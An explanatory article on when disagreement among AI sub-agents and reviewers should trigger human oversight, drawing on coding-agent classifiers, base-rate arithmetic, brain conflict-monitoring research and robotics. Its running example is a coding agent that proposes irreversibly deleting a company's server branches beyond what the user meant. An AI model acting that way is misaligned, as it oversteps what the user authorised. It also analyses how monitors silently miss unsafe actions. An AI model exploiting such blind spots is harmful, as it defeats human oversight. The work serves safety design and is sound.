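# Whether disagreement among sub-agents is a trustworthy signal for calling in human oversight

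## Sub-agents, disagreement and when to call a human

Many AI systems now consist of several language models, or several separately prompted copies of one model, that share a job. Each is called a sub-agent (or component). For instance, one sub-agent might write code while another checks each command before it runs. Such systems act faster than anyone can read, so their designers need a rule for escalation, which means pausing an action and passing the decision to a human. A common rule is to escalate when the sub-agents disagree, that is, when they return different verdicts on the same question or proposed action. Disagreement is an attractive trigger because a program can detect it without having the right answer. How trustworthy it is depends on how often unsafe actions cause disagreement and how often harmless ones do.

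For example, a user might ask a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work kept separate from the main code) in a company's shared code repository. The agent lists the branches on the company's server and proposes a command that deletes every branch matching a pattern. Two reviewers, sub-agents that judge what another sub-agent proposes, assess the command separately. One objects because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The other approves the command because the user did ask for a clean-up. The system then holds the command for a person to decide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts the request and the deletion from the company's internal log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code, but the two reviewers are hypothetical.

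Real teams can be far larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers. In 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them, the agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. No human approver could have kept up with the team's actions. A classifier (here, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline.

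An agent could also decide for itself when to ask a human, but models differ greatly in when they do. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compared models on binary prediction tasks and found that the implicit escalation thresholds of Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-397B, two sizes of the same model, differed by 25 percentage points. Those of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 points, and neither scale nor architecture alone predicted a model's threshold. Longer reasoning combined with an explicit statement of the costs brought decisions close to optimal, so the problem looks fixable, at least where someone knows the costs. Still, an operator who has not measured a model's threshold has good reason to want a trigger outside the model, and a second opinion is the obvious candidate.

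### Voters, reviewers and repeated samples

Second opinions come in different arrangements, and "disagreement" means something slightly different in each.

With equal voters, several sub-agents answer the same question separately and no answer outranks the others. *DiscernBench* (2026), a test of how agents cooperate in institutional settings, has three specialist agents each label a scenario as needing oversight or not, and recommend cooperating, refusing or escalating. If the recommendations conflict, each specialist reads the others' reasons and judges again, under a prompt that includes the sentence "Disagreement itself is not evidence." A conflict therefore leads to more deliberation among the agents and does not automatically bring in a person. Microsoft sells a looser version of this design, called Council, which runs an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model on the same research question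 (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*). A judge model then summarises where the two reports agree and diverge, and the reader has to resolve the differences.

Coding tools more commonly pair a proposer with a reviewer. The proposing agent already favors its action, so the only possible disagreement is an objection from the reviewer. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, and Cursor has a similar check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents Codex's separate reviewing agent. Not every objection reaches a person in Claude Code, Codex or GitHub's rubber duck agent. Claude Code returns a refusal to the agent with a reason, so that it can try a safer route, and brings in the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Codex also tries to recover by itself first.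 GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a critic that only reports problems in a plan or a piece of code, and the main agent decides what to do about them.

Repeated sampling is easy to set up because it needs only one model. The system asks the model the same question several times, and the answers can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. But the variation shows only how uncertain that one model is. If the model strongly favours a wrong reading of what "clean up" authorises, it will repeat that reading in every sample. GitHub therefore runs its critic on a model from a different family, which is less likely to have the same blind spots. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), which uses disagreement among agents to route content-moderation cases to people, lists repeated runs and panels of different models as separate checks that its method still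 needs.

The branch-deletion example combines two of these arrangements, because the coding agent makes a proposal and the two reviewers vote on it as equals. The disagreement that matters there is between the reviewers.

### Counting disagreement

The simplest measure is pairwise disagreement, the share of sub-agent pairs whose verdicts differ. Five sub-agents form ten pairs. If four sub-agents pass a command and one flags it, four of the ten pairs differ, so the pairwise disagreement is 0.4.

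Vote entropy measures how evenly the votes spread over the possible verdicts. In the form that *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) sets out, with logarithms to base 2 so that the unit is the bit,

$$H = -\sum_{y} \frac{v(y)}{C}\,\log_2 \frac{v(y)}{C}$$

where v(y) is the number of votes for verdict y and C is the number of voters. For the 4 to 1 split this is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or 0.72 bits.

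| Votes among five | Pairwise disagreement | Vote entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.97 |

The designer of a five-reviewer panel can therefore choose to escalate on any dissent or only on a 3 to 2 split. With two reviewers there is no such choice, because they either agree or disagree, and both measures are either 0 or 1.

Vote entropy comes from query by committee, which machine-learning researchers developed in the 1990s to save on human labelling. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) describes the most basic version. The algorithm draws two models at random from those that fit the data so far and has both classify a new example. If they disagree, it asks a human for the correct label. Wrong agreement did less harm in that setting, because the committee only lost a chance to learn, whereas two reviewers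 who agree on a wrong verdict let the command run.

A toy case from the same work shows that vote entropy ignores how uncertain each model is. Four models estimate the chance that a coin lands heads. For a red coin, their estimates are 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60, so all four vote heads and the vote entropy is zero. For a blue coin, their estimates are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, so the vote ties and the entropy is at its maximum. Yet every estimate for both coins is close to 50%. Ignoring that uncertainty is useful in query by committee, because the best guess for the red coin really is settled. It might be more of a problem for a safety designer, since four reviewers who each put a command at 45% likely to be unsafe would unanimously let it through.

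### Misses, false alarms and base rates

An alarm can fail by not flagging an unsafe action (a miss) or by flagging a safe one (a false alarm). Flagging everything eliminates misses and flagging nothing eliminates false alarms, so neither rate means much without the other.

Anthropic reports both false alarms and misses for Claude Code. Its classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no pass, with instructions to err toward blocking. A slower pass with written reasoning then checks whatever the first pass flagged. The fast pass alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped the user's wishes. With both passes, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%, though with only 52 cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined,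 the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words authorized it, which is the lenient reviewer's error in the branch example.

These two passes are a pair of sub-agents, one model under two prompts, and we can count their disagreements by subtraction. The fast pass objected and the slow pass then cleared the call in about 810 of the 10,000 ordinary calls and roughly a tenth of the 52 overstepping actions. Anthropic always follows the slow pass in these cases and does not call a human. Escalating each of these disagreements would have put that tenth of the overstepping actions in front of a person, but it would also have caused about eight interruptions per hundred ordinary calls.

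In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model score the risk of 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be ambiguous or deceptive. Avoiding all misses required flagging nearly all the safe actions too. Turan also had three model "personas" label the actions, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one 45. So two reviewers may disagree just because they tolerate different amounts of risk, without either having made a mistake in the ordinary sense. Counting misses and false alarms also depends on labels that reasonable judges would sometimes dispute.

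How much an alarm is worth depends as well on the base rate, the share of all actions that are unsafe before any check. The useful quantity for the person who gets called is precision, the share of alarms that concern something truly unsafe. With base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,(1-m)}{b\,(1-m) + (1-b)\,f}$$

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates, and precision depends mostly on f. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Because intrusions are much rarer than normal events, the false-alarm rate limits such a detector more than its ability to spot intrusions does. The journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the required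 false-alarm rate may sometimes be too low to achieve.

Base rates for coding agents seem to be low. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported OpenAI's account of a monitor that covered tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one run in 10,000, set off alerts of moderate severity. Many of these were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The rate is an imperfect guide because it excludes whatever the monitor missed and, presumably, many mistakes too minor to count as "moderate".

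Low precision also weakens the safeguard. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI let its automated code reviewer miss somewhat more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that people bypass a noisy check. A trustworthy trigger therefore has to miss few problems and raise no more alarms than people will tolerate. How many alarms are worth tolerating depends on how much harm a miss would do.

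### Ten thousand actions and two reviewers

Suppose the coding agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are unsafe. Each reviewer misses 20% of the unsafe actions and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one reviewer doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. This is optimistic, because models often fail on the same cases. On average, both reviewers then flag 64% of the unsafe actions (0.8 × 0.8), both pass 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and they disagree on the remaining 32%. They also disagree on just under 4% of the safe actions (2 × 0.02 × 0.98).

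| Outcome | Unsafe actions | Safe actions | Total | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 12.8 | 4.0 | 16.8 | 76% |
| Reviewers split | 6.4 | 391.2 | 397.6 | 1.6% |
| Both pass | 0.8 | 9,584.8 | 9,585.6 | 0.008% |

A person who checks every case on which the two reviewers disagree sees about 398 cases, of which about 6 are unsafe, or one in 62. Disagreement raises the chance that an action is unsafe from 0.2% to 1.6%, an eightfold increase. It is still much weaker evidence than a joint objection, because three in four actions that both reviewers object to are unsafe. Both reviewers catch about 13 of the 20 unsafe actions, so those never cause a disagreement. A system that escalates disagreements therefore also needs a rule that blocks or escalates actions both reviewers object to.

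Adding a second reviewer catches about 3 more unsafe actions and sends about 200 more cases to a person, assuming that the person always decides correctly. One reviewer alone, with every flag going to a person, would generate about 216 cases and miss 4 unsafe actions. Two reviewers, with splits and joint objections both going to a person, would generate 414 and miss about 1. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions in which 720 went to the reviewing agent. It denied 7, and in 3 of those the system stopped to ask the user. By that standard, asking a person about 398 splits is a lot, though it is still fewer than the 720 questions that manual approval would have required.

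Most of the burden comes from the reviewers' 2% false-alarm rate. If both reviewers instead had the rates that Anthropic measured for its full classifier, 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses, they would disagree on about 85 actions, of which about 6 would still be unsafe. The base rate of unsafe actions matters just as much. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were unsafe, the original pair would disagree 673 times, and nearly half of those disagreements would involve an unsafe action. A disagreement rule that performs well on a test set full of dangerous actions can therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary work, where such actions are rare.

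Examining splits cannot reveal the unsafe actions in the "both pass" row, and the number of splits is a poor guide to how many there are. Suppose two much worse reviewers each miss 80% of unsafe actions. They still split on 6.4 of the 20, because 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 equals 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, but now both pass 12.8 unsafe actions and both catch 0.8. An operator who tracked only how often unsafe actions appeared among the splits would see no difference between this pair and the earlier one.

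Nobody notices a silent failure in normal operation, because an unsafe action that both reviewers pass looks like the thousands of safe ones around it in the logs. Trębacz and colleagues warn about teams that start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. To count silent failures, someone has to plant actions already known to be unsafe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test, with a human and a classifier as the two checkers. In each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. These figures imply that both checkers stopped 137 commands, disagreed on 806, and passed 110. Two checkers with the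 same catch rates and independent errors would both have passed about 100.

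## How the brain may use conflict as an alarm

The brain faces a similar problem, because it runs many processes at once, most of them habitual, and has to determine when habit is not enough. Psychologists call the ability to override a habitual response in favor of a goal cognitive control. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) argued that existing theories explained what control does but not what triggers it, as if a little person in the head "just knows" when to step in. They proposed that the brain monitors itself for response conflict, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses, and strengthens control when conflict is high. This is probably the best natural precedent for calling in oversight when sub-agents disagree, and it includes a precise model.

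### The Stroop task

The standard example is the Stroop task, in which participants see a color word and name the color of its ink. They answer more slowly when the word "red" appears in green ink (an incongruent trial) than when it appears in red ink (a congruent trial) or when the ink merely colors a row of Xs. Reading is so automatic that the word prompts "red" while the ink prompts "green", and the participant has to overcome the urge to say "red" to answer "green".

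Botvinick and colleagues started from a published neural-network model of the task and kept its original settings. Each unit in the network has an activation level, and the units excite or inhibit one another. One set of units represents the ink color and another the word, and both feed two response units, one for "red" and one for "green". The response units inhibit each other, so one eventually dominates. Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, a runnable version of the model, gives the word pathway a weight of 2.5 into the responses and the color pathway 1.5, to reflect people's tendency to read the word. A separate task unit for color naming compensates by boosting the color pathway, and this boost represents cognitive control in the model.

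On an incongruent trial, the word and the ink color activate different response units, and for a while both units are active. They compete more strongly when the boost from control is weaker. Conflict therefore tends to be high when control is too weak for the task, which makes conflict a sensible signal to monitor.

### Putting a number on conflict

To the existing model the researchers added a single unit that measures conflict among the responses. They used a quantity called energy, which comes from John Hopfield's work on neural networks:

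$$\text{conflict} = -\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\, w_{ij}$$

Here a is the activation of a response unit and w is the weight of the connection between two units, which is negative when they inhibit each other. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) point out in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* that with only two response units, the sum reduces to the product of the two activations, scaled by the strength of the inhibition. The table sets that scaling factor to 1 and compares the product with the entropy of the two activations, each taken as a share of their total. This is the same measure as the vote entropy used earlier for panels of reviewers.

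| Activations of the two responses | Conflict (product) | Entropy of the shares (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures are higher for the even split than for the lopsided one. Entropy is the same for two equally strong responses as for two equally weak ones, but the product is 81 times larger for the strong pair. The product depends on strength by design, because Botvinick and colleagues wanted a measure that met three requirements from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne: conflict should grow with the strength of the competing responses and with their number, and it should peak when they are equally strong. Bare verdicts from AI reviewers leave out that strength, as in the coin example earlier.

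Botvinick and colleagues discuss alternatives to energy as a measure of conflict, including one from an early AI system. In 1992, about three decades before coding agents, Dean Pomerleau described a system that escalated on internal conflict. Its neural network steered a vehicle from camera images. On an ordinary road, the network's outputs formed a single bell-shaped bump centered on the right direction. At a fork, both roads activated the outputs at once and distorted the bump. The system measured the distortion and, when it was large, signaled that the network needed outside steering guidance.

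### From conflict to control

In the second half of the model, conflict on one trial changes the strength of control on the next:

$$C_{t+1} = \lambda\, C_t + (1-\lambda)(\alpha E_t + \beta)$$

C is the level of control, E is the conflict on trial t, α and β are scaling constants, and λ (between 0 and 1) sets how slowly control changes. Suppose, with made-up values, that λ is 0.5, α is 4, β is 1 and control is at 1.5. A trial with a conflict of 0.25 raises control to 1.75, while a trial with a conflict of 0.09 lowers it to 1.43. The loop therefore also relaxes control when conflict is low, and it adjusts control by degrees instead of switching it on or off. The signal is also crude, because in these simulations it determines only how strongly control acts. The task instructions have already fixed what control acts on.

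Botvinick and colleagues used this loop to simulate three known effects. In the flanker task, participants identify the middle letter of a string such as SSHSS and try to ignore the surrounding letters, which distract them less if the previous trial also had conflicting letters. In the Stroop task, a mismatched word interferes less when such trials are common; their share ranged from 12.5% to 37.5% in the experiment the researchers simulated. And in simple two-choice tasks, people become slower and more accurate after an error. The loop reproduced all three effects, but the researchers had to fit its constants separately for each task. The simulations therefore show that such a loop could produce the behavior, but they don't show that the brain contains one.

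They proposed that the conflict detector was the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Many researchers had thought it detected errors. In 1998 the group tested the two ideas against each other. Participants in a brain scanner watched letters appear one at a time. They pressed one key for an X that followed an A, and another key for anything else. Because 70% of the letter pairs were an A followed by an X, conflict was high when some other letter followed the A, or when an X followed some other letter. Activity in the dACC rose on errors, as the older view implied. But activity in the same spot also rose when participants answered high-conflict pairs correctly.

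Two later scanning experiments, which Botvinick and colleagues also describe, separated conflict from control. In one, the group varied how often incongruent Stroop trials came up. When these trials were rare, participants were slower on them, presumably because they were focusing less on the ink, and the dACC responded more strongly. The other experiment found the same pattern in the flanker task, where the dACC responded more to a conflicting trial if the previous one had been easy. These results fit an alarm better than a region that exerts control, which one would expect to be most active when control was strongest.

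None of this showed that the alarm changes anything, and Botvinick and colleagues called their own evidence for that step indirect. In 2004 Kerns and colleagues tested it more closely, again with the Stroop task and a scanner. Stronger dACC activity on a conflict trial predicted more activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps maintain goals, and a larger adjustment in behavior on the next trial. They controlled for repeated stimuli, which can speed up responses without any change in control. This is still a correlation, but the dACC activity came before the adjustment, as the theory requires.

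### Noticing an error just after making it

People often know at once that they have pressed the wrong key. Yeung and colleagues cite an experiment in which young adults reported 79% of their errors when they had a second to do so, and 56% when the next stimulus arrived after 150 milliseconds. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a related signal, the error-related potential (usually called "error-related negativity" or ERN in the literature). This dip in voltage begins around the time of the wrong response and peaks roughly 100 milliseconds later. Its most likely source is the dACC.

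Conflict theory can explain how the brain detects an error even if the correct response wasn't available when it acted. In fast tasks, many errors occur because the participant responds before the stimulus has had its full effect. Processing then continues, and the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still active, so the two conflict. Another common explanation is that the brain compares the response it made with the correct one, but this leaves open why a brain that already had the correct response available didn't give it.

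Suppose that when someone presses the wrong key, the wrong response has an activation of 0.6 and the correct one 0.1, so conflict is 0.06. A moment later both might be at 0.5, which raises conflict to 0.25, before the wrong response fades. In the simulation by Yeung and colleagues, the extra conflict on error trials peaked 80 milliseconds after the response, close to the timing of the real potential. No part of the model contains the right answer in advance or checks anything against it. Yeung and colleagues also cite the psychologists Rabbitt and Vyas, who had earlier compared choosing a response to counting a committee's votes. An early count can give the wrong result, and the mistake becomes apparent as the remaining votes come in.

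Some early findings seemed to contradict this account. Scheffers (1999), in *Performance Monitoring*, found that the potential was insensitive to response competition in the flanker task and concluded that the data gave the conflict idea little support. A later flanker experiment seemed even harder to reconcile with the account, because the potential was larger after errors on congruent trials, where all the letters call for the same response, than after errors on incongruent ones. Other researchers objected that no such dip follows correct responses on high-conflict trials.

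Yeung and colleagues answered these objections by working out when conflict occurs in the model. When the response is correct, most of the conflict comes before the key press. They matched this earlier conflict to a different scalp potential, which appears about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus, and an experiment with 16 students confirmed their predictions about the two potentials. The puzzle about congruent errors has a similar solution. After a hasty error on HHHHH, every letter supports the correct response, which therefore rises quickly and conflicts with the wrong one. After an error on SSHSS, the flankers slow this rise. This is a good reply because the model produces the surprising result without being adjusted to do so. However, some studies also report small dips after correct responses, which Yeung and colleagues concede their model cannot produce.

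### Errors that cause little conflict

All this depends on good evidence arriving late. If the stimulus is so blurred that an H looks like an S, further processing only supports the wrong response, because the model's separate pathways all work from the same blurred stimulus. The wrong response might settle at 0.8 and the correct one at 0.05, for a conflict of 0.04, and the participant would carry on as if the response were correct.

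Conflict can reveal poor evidence. A blurred letter that looks equally like an H and an S activates both responses, which creates high conflict, so Botvinick and colleagues predicted that people would respond more slowly and more accurately after a badly degraded stimulus, even if they had responded to it correctly. In some blocks of the 1998 experiment, the letters were missing 90% of their pixels. The error rate rose from 2.5% to about 30%, and dACC activity was still higher on errors than on correct responses. The errors to worry about are therefore those where the evidence points firmly to the wrong response or gives the correct one no support.

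Scalp recordings are broadly consistent with this. Scheffers found that the error-related potential shrank when the stimulus had low contrast, and that it was large when participants believed they had made an error. Participants detected impulsive errors because processing after the response could still establish what they should have done. When the stimulus was poor, they could not tell whether they had been right. Scheffers took this as support for the comparison account, but it doesn't distinguish that account from conflict theory. Both require the correct response to become active at some point, so both imply a weak signal when it never does.

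Hughes and Yeung (2011) made a cleaner comparison in *Dissociable correlates of response conflict and error awareness in error-related brain activity*. They used one flanker task and produced errors either by conflict or by masking the stimulus so that people could barely see it. The potential was significantly larger in the conflict condition. They had matched the two conditions for overall performance, so the difference can't simply reflect how hard the task was.

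Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, removed all evidence of the correct response on some trials. Participants chose among three responses to a central letter, and the letters on either side always called for a wrong one. On a third of trials, a mask replaced the central letter, so participants could not know the correct response. They did know from the instructions that responding to the flankers was always an error. When they did so anyway, their brain activity showed no detectable error-related potential. Yet 21 of the 33 participants reported about 82% of these errors, nearly the same rate as when they could see the letter. The other 12 mostly failed to report them.

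The absence of the potential is the less certain half of this result, because the potential may have been small rather than absent. The trials without a central letter had no correct responses to use as a baseline, so the researchers took one from trials in which the letter was visible for 133 milliseconds. The difference from that baseline was a negligible 0.08 microvolts. Compared with trials in which the letter was visible for 250 milliseconds, the difference was 0.55 microvolts and statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to a difference between the two baselines.

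The behavior is more striking because most participants caught errors without knowing the right answer and with little or no help from conflict. They could do this because they had a rule about which responses were never acceptable. A coding system could similarly have a fixed rule against deleting anything on the company's server without explicit permission. This rule would stop the branch deletion even if both reviewers misread the request in the same way.

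### Lesions, single neurons and the defenders' reply

For an AI designer, whether the brain really uses conflict to adjust control matters much more than which tissue detects it. If the brain doesn't use conflict this way, the precedent is only an attractive model. Botvinick and colleagues proposed a direct test, predicting that damage to the dACC would weaken the adjustments that follow conflict and errors.

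Studies of patients with dACC damage have had mixed results. In 2005 Fellows and Farah tested four people with such damage and found normal adjustments to conflict and normal slowing after errors. In 2012 Sheth and colleagues tested patients before and after surgeons destroyed a small part of the dACC to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, and found that the adjustment to recent conflict disappeared. Both studies were small. Natural lesions also differ in extent, and people who have lived with one for years may have found other ways to cope. The dACC probably contributes to these adjustments in some people and tasks without being indispensable.

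Damage farther forward has a more specific effect. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* compared people with lesions of the rostral anterior cingulate, in front of the dACC, with two control groups. The patients' error-related potential was much smaller, but they could still report their errors. This fits the missing-letter experiment, where people were also aware of an error without the early signal. The finding provides little evidence about the adjustments.

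Recordings from monkeys complicate this account further. *Single Medial Prefrontal Neurons Cope with Error* (Michelet, Bioulac and colleagues, 2009) reports that during a task modeled on the Stroop task, most of the neurons recorded in the anterior cingulate were biased toward evaluating wrong actions, which looks more like error detection than conflict detection. *Conflict detection and resolution in macaque frontal eye fields* (Yao and Vanduffel, 2024) reports conflict signals in a different area, one that helps to direct eye movements. Neurons there registered conflict about 100 milliseconds after the cue that caused it, much sooner than human scalp recordings had suggested.

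In people, electrodes inside the brain do detect conflict signals in the anterior cingulate. *Cascade of neural processing orchestrates cognitive control in human frontal cortex* reports them during the Stroop task, along with similar signals in three other frontal areas. The signals were larger on trials with slower responses, even after the researchers accounted for whether the word and the ink matched, so they seem to track how much competition a participant actually experienced. These recordings pool the activity of many cells. In 2019, Fu and colleagues published recordings from individual neurons in patients doing the Stroop task. The neurons that signaled errors were largely separate from those that signaled conflict, which is a problem for the claim that error detection is just conflict detection a moment later.

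Defenders of the theory can reasonably explain why conflict signals are so widespread. Botvinick and colleagues suggested from the start that each region might detect its own conflicts, for example through the total activity of its inhibitory cells, and pass the result to the dACC. If so, we should expect conflict signals in the frontal eye fields.

They also thought that the dACC registers several kinds of evidence that control is falling short, not only conflict, and that conflict is special because it can give warning before anything has gone wrong. The dACC responds to pain, for example, and an error-like potential follows when an experimenter tells people that they were wrong, though neither case involves an obvious clash of responses. This broader view makes the theory more plausible as biology but harder to refute, since almost any activity in the dACC could count as another kind of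 warning.

Separate error neurons are the hardest finding to reconcile with the conflict theory. They could be downstream of the conflict signal and respond only when conflict follows an action, in which case the account by Yeung and colleagues would still hold in a modified form. But they could equally carry out the comparison that the conflict theory was meant to replace or, as one rival theory holds, signal a prediction error (a gap between the expected and actual outcome).

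## The case for asking a human when AI components disagree

Engineers can use conflict as an alarm whether or not the brain does. Training pushes competent models toward the same answer when the evidence settles a question, but otherwise accidents such as a network's random starting weights determine what each model answers. Reasonably independent models therefore disagree on cases their training didn't settle, and a person may know more about those cases. In the branch-deletion example, the request doesn't make clear whether "old branches" includes those on the company's server, but the user knows.

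A split is also informative in a way that one model's confidence is not, because two models that give different answers to a question with one right answer cannot both be right. If each model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, they are both right on 81% of questions, both wrong on 1% and split on 18%. An answer they share is right almost 99% of the time, while either model's answer in a split is right only half the time. If each question had ten equally likely wrong answers instead of one, the models would give the same wrong answer only once in a thousand questions. Real models' errors are often not independent, which would change all these figures.

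### From committees to robots

The idea goes back to *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), which introduced a method of asking a human for a label when models disagree. The paper studied the method on the high-low game, in which the learner has to find a threshold on a line. Suppose earlier labels place the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, and two committee members guess 0.45 and 0.55. They disagree about the point 0.5, and asking about it halves the remaining range. If each query does this, the error falls exponentially with the number of queries, and twenty queries shrink the range about a millionfold. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that a committee of two is enough for this exponential fall, provided each query yields at least some minimum amount of information.

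The game also shows when the members' agreement can be trusted. Below 0.4 and above 0.6, they agree and must be right. At 0.42 they also agree, but if the true threshold is 0.41, both are wrong.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) applied the committee idea to modern neural networks with deep ensembles. The designer trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and combines the predictions. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) fitted ten networks to eight points on a wavy curve. The spread of the networks' predictions looked much like the uncertainty from a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

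They then used this spread to decide when a robot's "novice" controller may act during training. The novice is an ensemble that learns by imitating an expert, and its uncertainty is the variance of the actions its members propose. The novice acts only if this variance is low and its average action is close to the expert's. Otherwise the expert acts.

Menda and colleagues also tested each rule alone. On a simulated pendulum, the closeness rule let the novice act in scattered and often dangerous states where its action matched the expert's by chance. The doubt rule kept it near states it had already seen. In a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced a better novice for the same loss in joint performance. Disagreement within the ensemble was therefore a better guide than direct comparison with the expert, which strongly supports using it as the signal. However, *CubeDAgger* (2025),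 a later method that uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, points out that the expert has to supply an action at every step, so the experiments did not test whether the doubt rule saves the expert's time.

Menda and colleagues conceded that their rule conflates familiarity with safety. A robot may know a narrow passage well and still have little room for error there. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore added a second trigger, a learned estimate of the risk that the robot will fail its task. The supervisor sets a budget, such as asking for help on 1% of time steps, and the system derives its thresholds from that. In simulation, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder:

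| Trigger | Success without help, after training | Success with a person on call | Calls per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 |
| Disagreement only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 |

When a person was available to help, requesting help based on disagreement alone worked nearly as well as using both disagreement and risk as triggers. Using risk alone worked worse, but the robot then requested help much less often, which put risk at some disadvantage in the comparison. Both triggers mattered for training the robot to work unaided.

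Hoque and colleagues also had ten people each supervise three simulated robots. When ThriftyDAgger decided when to call the participants, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average. When the participants watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1, even though the participants stepped in more often. Ten people is a small sample, but the result supports the practical argument that a decent alarm can work better than constant monitoring, because one person can't watch several machines closely.

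### Second opinions between language models

A language model can be confident in a wrong answer, in which case its own uncertainty gives no warning. *Act or Escalate?* found that models misjudge their own accuracy when they decide whether to involve a human. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a second model could help. In their example, one model confidently but wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A second model reads the answer and assigns "1942" a low probability. The warning signal is how improbable the answer's words are, on average, according to the second model, which doesn't have to write anything itself.

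They scored each alarm by its AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer sets off a stronger alarm than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. They also compared several other signals, using pairs in which the second model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first:

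| Signal | MMLU | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model gives a different answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Variation among ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Second model's verdict on whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Plain disagreement between two answers did best on three of the four tests and nearly tied on the other. Asking the second model to judge the answer was close to useless, which is a problem for systems that pair a proposer with a reviewer. But these were small open models with at most eight billion parameters, and today's reviewers are far more capable. The second model in each pair was also the better one, so some of the benefit comes from comparing an answer with a better answer. That doesn't explain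 all of the benefit, because on MMLU the surprise signal worked just as well between models of similar accuracy from different families.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that variation among one model's repeated answers reveals ambiguity in the question, while differences between models reveal gaps in what a model knows. Adding the two together detected errors better than methods based on repeated answers alone. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, advise basing the decision to call a human on the votes agents cast before they consult one another.

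### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

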